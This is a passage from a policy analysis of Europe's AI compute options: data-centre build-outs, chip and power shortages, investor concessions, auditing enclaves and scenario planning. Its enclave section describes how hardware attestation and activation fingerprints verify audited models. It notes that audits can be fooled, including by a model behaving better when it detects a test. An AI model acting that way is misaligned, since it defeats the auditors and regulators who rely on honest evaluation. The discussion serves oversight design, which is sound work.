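The group behind the story holds the same position. In its answers to common questions, Europe 2031 (2026) accepts a serious chance that advanced AI goes badly wrong, at worst causing human extinction. It supports the AI Act's Code of Practice and argues that Europe must keep its agency "if it is to do anything at all". Negele told Jahangir that the group had wrestled with whether to give more room to biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but mostly left them out to keep the story simple.

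Weiler answered that means and ends are hard to separate. A build-out might accelerate frontier AI, give American developers more power, and undermine the rules Europe would later want to use. She thinks the group is repeating Anthropic's mistake of assuming that a race was inevitable and trying to be near the front of it. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, quoted by Schaefer, also opposed copying the American model, because of the safety consequences.

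The defenders are right that a Europe without agency can do little about AI risk, but this supports a procurement law or a coalition as much as it supports American-owned data centres. Europe may also have to choose what to use its leverage for. The coalition that Juijn and colleagues propose could demand either access or safer models, and a government that has just bargained for access will be reluctant to risk losing it by demanding safer models.

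Weiler's position also has a gap, because American companies might build the data centres in Texas if Europe turned them away. AI would then develop just as fast, and Europe would have less influence over it. Her objection is therefore much stronger if European sites would add to the world's computing power than if they would only replace sites elsewhere.

### Whether European sites would speed up AI

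A data centre needs chips and electricity. If the world makes too few chips, a new site near Lyon gets chips that would otherwise have gone to Texas, and the world total stays the same. If finished chips are sitting unused for lack of electricity, a new site brings them into use sooner.

Europe 2031 takes the first view, but concedes in a footnote that data centres could open sooner if European sites got power faster than other Western ones. It adds that the effect could also go the other way, since some companies might choose Europe for political reasons despite a longer wait.

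There is good evidence of a chip shortage. In June 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that demand exceeded the company's supply (Wang 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen 2026) reports that three months later, TSMC's newest production lines and its advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit, were still in short supply. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* finds that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's supply of this packaging and of high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of advanced processor production. AI companies could therefore still take processor capacity from phone makers, but hardly any packaging or memory was left. All three big memory suppliers are effectively sold out, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip components explorer* forecasts that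 the memory shortage will last through 2027.

Others see electricity as the limit. *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the new constraint in America is how quickly a large data centre can get a grid connection. Patrizio's *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (2026) reported in July that as much as half of that year's planned capacity could be late. According to ANI's *AI Data Center Demand Outstrips Supply by 12 GW* (2026), the broker Jefferies put data-centre supply in 2025 at 8.9 gigawatts and demand at 21.1, and blamed the gap on shortages of labour, equipment and power. Bryant's *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* (2026) also points to permit delays.

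Building in Europe would relieve only some of these shortages. Grid connections and permits are local, so a European site that has both would avoid the American queues for them. Electrical equipment comes largely from a world market, so a European site would compete with other buyers for the same supply.

A shortage of either chips or electricity would push up the cost of renting an H100, because the rent covers a building and a power supply as well as the chip. The rising cost therefore doesn't show which of the two is in short supply.

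For now, the supply of chips probably limits the world's total computing power, while the supply of electricity determines where companies install the chips, and shortages of it delay particular sites by months. That favours the build-out's defenders, but only for 2026 and 2027. Most of the extra European capacity would open in 2030 or 2031, and nobody knows which shortage will be worse by then.

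The defenders also face a trade-off, because Europe's main offer to American developers is speed. If special zones did supply power faster than Texas, some chips would come into use earlier, and AI development would speed up a little. European sites as slow as today's would avoid that acceleration but attract few developers.

A rough calculation shows how much is at stake. Suppose a build-out adds *A* gigawatts that would not have existed elsewhere, to a world total of 373 gigawatts growing by 25% a year. The world then reaches any given capacity earlier by this many years:

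ln(1 + *A*/373) / ln(1.25)

| Extra capacity in Europe | If all of it is new to the world | If half is new | If a quarter is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 GW (the 15% target) | 5 months | 2.5 months | 5 weeks |
| 10 GW (a more realistic build-out) | 6 weeks | 3 weeks | 11 days |

A build-out would more likely accelerate AI development by days or weeks than by five months. Five months would matter, since the length of the tasks that AI models can complete has been doubling in less than four months. But an acceleration that large would require Europe to meet a target that is out of reach, with chips that nobody else could have used.

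Two further effects are harder to calculate. First, using the European sites only for inference could still free chips for research elsewhere. A developer that moves its European customers to Lyon, for example, can use the chips that served them in Texas for research. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that most AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI, so how developers use their chips may matter more than adding a few per cent to the world total. Second, European orders might persuade chipmakers to build more factories, but this effect is probably small because chipmakers already have more orders than they can fill. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing roughly tenfold a year, while supply is growing three- to fourfold.

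### What investors ask for

Weiler also worries that a build-out would weaken European standards. Big industrial projects in Europe must meet fairly strict environmental and labour rules, which make them slower and more expensive. Companies lobby to loosen those rules and present what is good for them as good for everyone's competitiveness. When another forum member, David Mathers, asked what she had in mind, she admitted that she had done no serious research on this and that it was a general worry.

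Kaltheuner gives a more specific reason to expect concessions: American states already use them to compete for data centres, and Europe starts at a disadvantage. Existing concessions include sales-tax exemptions in most American states, Germany's looser efficiency rules, and the exception for American cloud services in the gigafactories' sovereignty rules.

However, Europe may not need to offer investors everything they like. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* models the returns on data centres in different countries and finds that how quickly they can get power matters most, while energy costs and tax incentives are secondary. If that is right, a government that offers tax breaks is giving away money for little effect. The Future Society is less sure that speed alone is enough.

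Speed doesn't always require lower standards. An authority can decide in six months instead of four years and still apply the same limits on noise and water use. The Special Compute Zones could lower standards, however, because a missed deadline would count as approval even if officials were still examining a problem. A government could avoid such approvals by hiring more officials. Spain's renewable-electricity requirement shows that a country can also add conditions, although it is too early to tell how many investors this will put off.

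The labour reform that *Europe 2031* proposes is meant to help European companies adopt AI faster. A data-centre investor would gain little from it.

The evidence that Europe is trading away its AI rules for data centres is weaker. Another participant in the forum exchange, pmanen, noted that American technology companies and the Trump administration were already pressing for European deregulation, including a suspension of the AI Act. It seemed odd to offer deregulation as a defence against American pressure. Somebody replied, fairly, that the recent amendments to the AI Act have nothing to do with building permits, in which Washington has apparently shown no interest. Still, the Carnegie Endowment warned in 2025 that deregulating in the name of innovation could damage democratic oversight and the strategic autonomy the EU wants to protect.

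The greater danger would come after the data centres opened, when a government whose budget and grid plans depended on a few American companies would hesitate to support a heavy fine or an order to withdraw a model. Parliamentary politics could make this worse. pmanen expects centre-right and liberal parties to vote for faster permits, but doubts that they would defend European jurisdiction. The social democrats might supply the missing votes in return for worker protections. EU countries that agreed on minimum conditions before seeking investors would at least avoid outbidding one another.

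### The safety case for hosting

Some researchers think a build-out would reduce AI risks, and The Future Society has collected their arguments. The strongest concerns jurisdiction. The AI Act applies when a developer places a model on the European market, so it gives regulators less power over a model that a company only uses internally. If the company trained that model in Sweden, European lawmakers would have firmer grounds to impose safety conditions on the site, such as inspections or a duty to report accidents during testing.

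This would need new legislation. It would help least in the build-out that Juijn and colleagues favour, which puts inference first, because a developer that disliked the conditions could run European customers' requests in Europe and train its riskiest models in the United States. Europe could still make one permit cover both activities, if developers wanted the site badly enough to agree.

Hosting would also let Europe impose know-your-customer rules, under which a data-centre operator must check who is renting its chips. These could stop a criminal group from renting a large cluster in Europe under a false name, but not from renting one elsewhere or running a small open-weight model on its own machines. Europe can already write such rules for its existing data centres.

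The argument about concentration is weaker. The Future Society reports the view that a powerful technology controlled by one or two entities is a single point of failure, and that spreading computing power across democracies lets more independent people notice a danger and respond. But an American company with sites in Ohio and Spain still has one management. The Spanish site would give European officials some power to intervene, but it would also add capacity for the developers that Weiler worries about.

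Proponents add that the main alternative to Europe is the Gulf, which has ties to Beijing and favors AI-enabled surveillance. But in Europe 2031's own forecast, about nine of the ten percentage points Europe gains come from the United States, most of the rest from China, and very little from the Gulf.

### How an auditing enclave works

Outside auditors usually test a model by sending it questions and reading the answers. To find a hidden flaw, they may need to examine the model's internal calculations or retrain a copy to see what it can do. Developers routinely refuse such access because they fear that their trade secrets or the model's weights will leak.

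An auditing enclave is a small, sealed-off group of chips where auditors can do this work without taking the weights away. An audit could run as follows:

1. The developer and the auditors agree on the tests and on which results may leave the enclave.
2. The chips produce a cryptographically signed statement of the software they are running, known as hardware attestation. Both sides check it.
3. The developer sends the weights in encrypted form. Only chips that have passed the check receive the key.
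4. The auditors run their tests inside the enclave. With each answer, the system stores a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations, called an activation commitment.
5. A checker repeats some of the calculations with the declared model and compares the fingerprints. If they don't match, somebody has used a different model or changed its settings.
6. The agreed results leave the enclave, and the operator deletes the weights.

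The Future Society writes that attestation and activation commitments together can already confirm which model and configuration produced an answer, with about 1% extra computation. Open-source versions work with standard software for running models. This would be a large improvement for the AI Office, which mostly has to rely on what developers declare about themselves.

An audit inside the enclave could still be fooled. The fingerprints show that the auditors tested the declared model, but customers may be using another one unless the developer's public service produces fingerprints too. A model could also behave better when it detects a test. Researchers have broken into protected chips that they could physically handle, so the enclave needs guards and an operator both sides trust.

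Enclaves can be small because auditors need only a few copies of a model, whereas a commercial service needs enough for millions of users. The Future Society thinks that tens to low hundreds of chips would plausibly be enough. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, fits on 19 H100 chips in compressed form and on 75 at full 16-bit precision. Two hundred chips would hold two full copies and leave some memory for the tests. They would draw 300 kilowatts at 1.5 kilowatts each, less than a hundred-thousandth of 55 gigawatts. Housing and equipping them would cost about $13 million at $44 billion per gigawatt, excluding guards and staff.

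A large build-out could still make developers more willing to cooperate. If a company already runs its model in a European data centre, setting aside a few racks there is a smaller step than sending the weights to a separate government site. But American companies already run many large data centres in Europe, and the AI Act already lets the Commission demand access to a model for testing. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness* recommends verification infrastructure as a measure in its own right, in the hope that Europe could become a trusted third party between the United States and China, which any agreement under the UN's proposed framework would probably need.

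The Commission could start with one enclave at an existing public supercomputer and one developer that has signed the Code of Practice. It would need that developer's cooperation, and also an American licence if the US government again put a model under export control.

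## Which measures hold up if AI develops differently than expected?

An auditing enclave would be useful whether AI progress speeds up or stalls, and Europe would lose little if nobody needed it. Most of the larger measures are riskier because their value depends more on how AI develops. For example, hosted data centres give Europe the most leverage when computing power is scarce, while the AI Act works best when developers are eager for customers. The Future Society wants researchers to say which scenarios a European compute strategy should plan for, since some uncertainty will remain whatever they find.

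### Forty policies and five scenarios

In *AI preparedness*, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) looked for policies that would help Europe in very different futures. It used five scenarios:

| Scenario | What happens | What Europe would need most |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Progress slows because data runs short and AI agents stay unreliable, while open-weight models spread | Wide adoption and protection against misuse |
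| Big AI | Progress continues at its present pace, but a few companies control the best models | Alternatives to suppliers that can dictate terms |
| Arms Race | The United States and China tighten export controls and neglect safety | Something to bargain with, and better cyber defence |
| Diplomacy | A serious incident or convincing evidence of danger leads governments to negotiate limits | Ways to check that others keep an agreement |
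| Takeoff | AI systems automate AI research, so progress feeds on itself | Expertise and computing power that are already in place |

CFG began with more than forty policies. Seven of its staff independently scored each from 1 to 3 for urgency, political feasibility and difficulty. They also noted where each policy would be especially valuable or might backfire, said how confident they were in recommending it, and each chose a top ten. CFG kept the twenty policies that did well across the scenarios, giving extra weight to confidence and top-ten votes.

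CFG rated six of the twenty measures as very urgent: a unified EU capital market, AI experts in government at close to industry pay, Special Compute Zones, AI-powered cyber defence, research to make models harder to misuse, and basic AI safety research. Of these, it scored basic safety research as the easiest to carry out and the capital market as the hardest to get through politically. The research on misuse also matters for Europe's fallback, because governments may ban open-weight models if criminals can always strip out the safeguards.

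The compute zones did well largely because they cost the public little and let companies decide whether to build. That supports preparing sites much more than it supports setting a fixed target, such as 15% of the world's computing power. CFG itself warns that Europe could invest too much as well as too little, and recommends using detailed demand scenarios to work out how much computing power Europe needs.

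These ratings are not independent support for the zones, because all seven scorers worked at CFG, which had already campaigned for the zones. Many of the policies also came from the assessment by Negele and colleagues, which CFG staff helped write. CFG acknowledges that the scores are subjective and only indicative. A survey of outsiders could test the scores. One suitable method is a policy Delphi, which Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) used in *Governing rapid technological change* to identify both the tensions experts see in European AI governance and the points on which they agree.

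The study is also less helpful to a government that can afford only five of the twenty policies, because it rates all twenty as urgent or very urgent. The published notes don't describe any of them as harmful in any scenario, and the scores don't account for how likely each scenario is. CFG says governments shouldn't pick single items from the package, since some depend on others. For example, a shared European AI laboratory would need the computing power that the zones are meant to attract. But the staff scored each policy separately, so the scores don't reflect these links.

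Selecting for robustness can also exclude good insurance, which by design pays off in only one future. Insurance is worth buying if

*p* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the probability of that future, *L* the damage the policy would prevent, and *c* its cost. Suppose a country spends €100 million on tested copies of open-weight models and the chips to run them. If there is a 5% chance that this prevents €3 billion of damage, the expected benefit is €150 million, even though the chips will probably never be needed for an emergency.

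None of the five scenarios is a financial crash. In Plateau, AI improves more slowly, but nothing forces companies to abandon half-built data centres.

### What the AI Office heard from its experts

The AI Office consulted a much larger group through its Expert Forum on Frontier AI, which first met on 23 April 2026 and included AI developers, investors, researchers, think tanks and government representatives. The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026), released on 15 July, summarises the views of more than 100 experts. They named computing power and the energy to run it as the most urgent priorities for the next two years. They also wanted more capital for growing companies, clearer copyright and data-protection rules for training data, and better conditions for keeping researchers in Europe.

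The experts thought the next one to two years could be decisive. They considered weaker models an imperfect substitute for frontier ones. They advised the EU to work out, with partners in the same position, what leverage it has and how to use it. They were already concerned about access when they met, seven weeks before the American order against Anthropic.

They seem to have agreed on removing obstacles to private investment, but only "some" also wanted public money for high-risk projects in which Europe might take the lead. Epotentia's *The gaps in Europe's Frontier AI Strategy*, which describes one company's submission to the Forum, gives a reason to doubt such funding. Epotentia has repeatedly seen EU research projects win funding to train a new model and finish eighteen months later, when three freely available models were already better.

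A separate group of experts reached a similar view in September. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) puts guaranteed access to foreign models ahead of building a European frontier model, because building one would cost so much. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner* that the strategy's backers include the economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager, and that it too calls for Europe to have 15% of the world's AI computing power by 2030.

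The Forum's priorities are weaker evidence than the number of experts suggests. People applied to take part, and many came from companies or investment firms that would gain from more computing power and capital. The European Commission's *Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI* set the Chatham House Rule for the discussions, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not say who said it. When the summary reports that "some" participants held a view, readers can't tell whether that means five people or fifty. The Commission has not officially adopted the findings.

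The AI Office promised to rank the recommendations and hold further workshops. Another part of the Commission had published the most concrete plan on access a week before the Forum's findings appeared. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) promises a "blueprint" by the end of 2026 for access to models with advanced hacking abilities. The blueprint will set out which authorities, infrastructure operators, security firms and researchers should qualify, and what the EU will do if a developer or a foreign government withdraws a model. The Commission will also explore buying access jointly. The blueprint won't oblige developers to do anything, so it will mostly help when they are willing and allowed to supply Europe.

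On computing power, the Commission opened the gigafactory call two weeks after publishing the findings. On 30 November, its special envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, gave President von der Leyen recommendations that included the 15% target for 2030 and a European chip design company. B.T.'s *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet* (2026) reports that Snabe had planned to deliver a full report in March but thought AI was moving too fast to wait. The recommendations are non-binding, according to The News International's *EU unveils ‘industrial AI blueprint’ to lead global race* (2026), though *Commissione UE punta al 15% di capacità di calcolo al 2030* (Cuomo, 2026) presents the target as the Commission's own.

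Snabe gives Europe 12 to 18 months to gain momentum in industrial AI, a deadline close to the Forum's. If both are right, governments should move quickly on measures they can finish in that time. Most new data centres would take longer.

### Five strategies in four futures

The five strategies differ more clearly under the following four futures than under CFG's scenarios. In two of the futures, AI improves quickly, and the United States restricts foreign access in one and lets its companies sell to everyone in the other. In the third, open-weight models are good enough for nearly all buyers. In the fourth, investors stop paying for new data centres. The entries in both tables below are the author's own reasoning and don't come from any study.

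| Strategy | Fast progress, restricted access | Fast progress, open access | Capable open models | Investment collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large build-out | Deters a full cut-off, if the sites open in time | Faster services and some tax revenue, but leverage that Europe doesn't need | Many chips to run the models, mostly in American hands | Unfinished sites, with grid connections that others can use |
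| AI gigafactories | Guaranteed computing time, but no closed models | Little, because commercial clouds offer more | Good places to adapt and run the models | Public contracts keep some open; others never open |
| European suppliers and open models | A fallback that works but soon becomes outdated | Some bargaining power over price, at the cost of weaker tools | Nearly the best models, under European control | Public contracts keep some suppliers alive |
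| Regulation | Little influence on companies that can do without Europe | Strong influence on companies that want European customers | Weak, since users can remove a model's safeguards | Probably strong, because developers need every customer |
| Supply-chain leverage | The best chance of a deal on access | Little to bargain for | Little for models, some for chips | Weak, because chipmakers order fewer machines |

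| Strategy | Future that suits it best | Loss if that future doesn't come | Time to take effect | Can Europe reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large build-out | Restricted access | Grid costs, concessions to investors, deeper dependence | Three to five years | Zones and future permits, yes; power lines and finished sites, no |
| AI gigafactories | Capable open models | Up to €10 billion of public money, partly for idle chips | About two years for the first phase | Until EuroHPC signs the contracts |
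| European suppliers and open models | Capable open models | Weaker or more expensive tools in public offices | Late 2028 under CADA, sooner if governments buy now | Mostly, as contracts expire |
| Regulation | Open access | Withheld products, American retaliation | Already in force | Yes, but frequent changes cost credibility |
| Supply-chain leverage | Restricted access | Strained relations, customers who look for substitutes | Months to agree on, a year or more to hurt | Preparations, yes; a threat once carried out, no |

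Data centres and lithography machines both give Europe leverage because the world wants more AI chips than it can get. If the AI market crashed, American companies would have little need for their European sites, and chipmakers would have little need for ASML's next machine. A government that relied on both would lose both sources of leverage together. Regulation complements either strategy, because developers short of revenue have more reason to accept European rules, but European governments might loosen those rules to keep struggling companies alive.

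Building European services on open-weight models is the only strategy that leaves Europe with working AI in all four futures. However, it depends on somebody continuing to publish good models, and it serves users poorly as long as American companies sell better ones without restriction.

At the end of 2026, Europe is between the scenarios of open access and capable open models. Europeans can buy most of the best models, and open-weight models are about six months behind. Regulation and European suppliers therefore help most now, while new computing power and supply-chain leverage are closer to insurance against American restrictions.

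### Where the strategies compete and where they help each other

American and European data centres compete most directly for electricity. An American company that already has money and chips could take over an old power station's grid connection while a gigafactory consortium is still waiting for its contract. A government can prevent this by reserving some connections for gigafactories. The seven gigafactories need about one gigawatt in total, or 5 to 10% of the capacity Europe is likely to have by 2031.

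The measures compete less for public money, because American companies would pay for most of the large build-out. Competition is tighter between the gigafactories' expansion and other AI research, which both need a share of the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034. Regulators, evaluators and European developers also want the same specialists. CFG writes that the AI Office hired mostly junior staff because of low salaries and slow procedures, whereas Britain's AI Security Institute recruited from OpenAI and DeepMind within months.

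Political support is harder to share. Voters and investors would hear that American data centres keep Europe safe, and also that CADA must keep American companies out of sensitive work. These claims can both be true if governments clearly define which work is sensitive. CFG would let foreign-owned sites run commercial services, and would consider European or public ownership for defence and intelligence. It is much harder to attract American investors while threatening to stop servicing the machines that print their chips.

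CFG suggests making that threat less drastic by escalating in steps. The EU could first limit access to joint chip research, then restrict the licensing of patents and designs, and only later attach conditions to maintenance. An EU fund would compensate companies such as ASML for lost sales, and governments would decide by qualified majority, so that Washington couldn't stop the measures just by pressuring the Dutch government. The early steps would be easier to undo than a full embargo, but they would also do less damage.

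Evaluating models helps almost every strategy. Staff who know how to test them can advise a hospital on when an open-weight model is good enough to replace a closed one, check what a developer reports under the AI Act, and estimate how much a cut-off would hurt. Cheap, secure energy would help the data centres. It would also strengthen Europe's bargaining position, because the United States could respond to European export limits by restricting gas supplies.

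### Cheap steps that keep options open

Governments can secure grid connections before they know who will use them. Based on Epoch AI's prices, a 500-megawatt data centre costs about $22 billion to build and equip. If preparing a site with permits and a grid connection cost $100 million, a government would risk less than 0.5% of the data centre's cost. But a reserved connection keeps other users waiting, so each reservation should lapse if no builder commits within a year or two.

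Governments should write access terms into the site permit from the start, because a company that has already built can refuse new conditions or sue. A permit could reserve computing power for European customers and auditors, and require the owner to give several months' notice before withdrawing that access. Strict terms might deter investors, so governments could try them on a few attractive sites first and see who still applies.

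The Commission plans to support an EU centre for evaluating models from 2027. According to its action plan, most leading outside evaluators are based elsewhere. National governments can hire specialists and practise switching models without waiting for the centre. A ministry could run one of its systems on an open-weight model for a day and record what stops working. This would cost little and might show that the planned fallback doesn't work.

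Preparing sites without building on them keeps options open, but a site gives Europe no leverage until it has a data centre. If Washington began rationing AI in 2028 and construction started only then, the data centre would open in 2029 or 2030. Governments that take the danger of rationing seriously would have to get some data centres built before they know whether they need them, preferably where local industry would want the computing power anyway.

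They could also agree in advance on what would make them do more or less:

- If companies commit to most of the prepared sites within a year, governments prepare more.
- If Washington starts requiring licences for chips going to Europe, they move critical services to the fallback and begin joint bargaining.
- If the best open-weight model falls more than a year behind, they put more effort into access agreements and reserve fewer contracts for European suppliers.
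- If the largest American companies cut their investment for two quarters in a row, governments pause new grid works for data centres and offer the connections to other industries.

The AI Office already follows some of these developments. According to Uuk, it gave the AI Act's Advisory Forum an overview of model capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research in November. It could also track chip licences, how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier, and the progress of data-centre projects, and publish the results every quarter.
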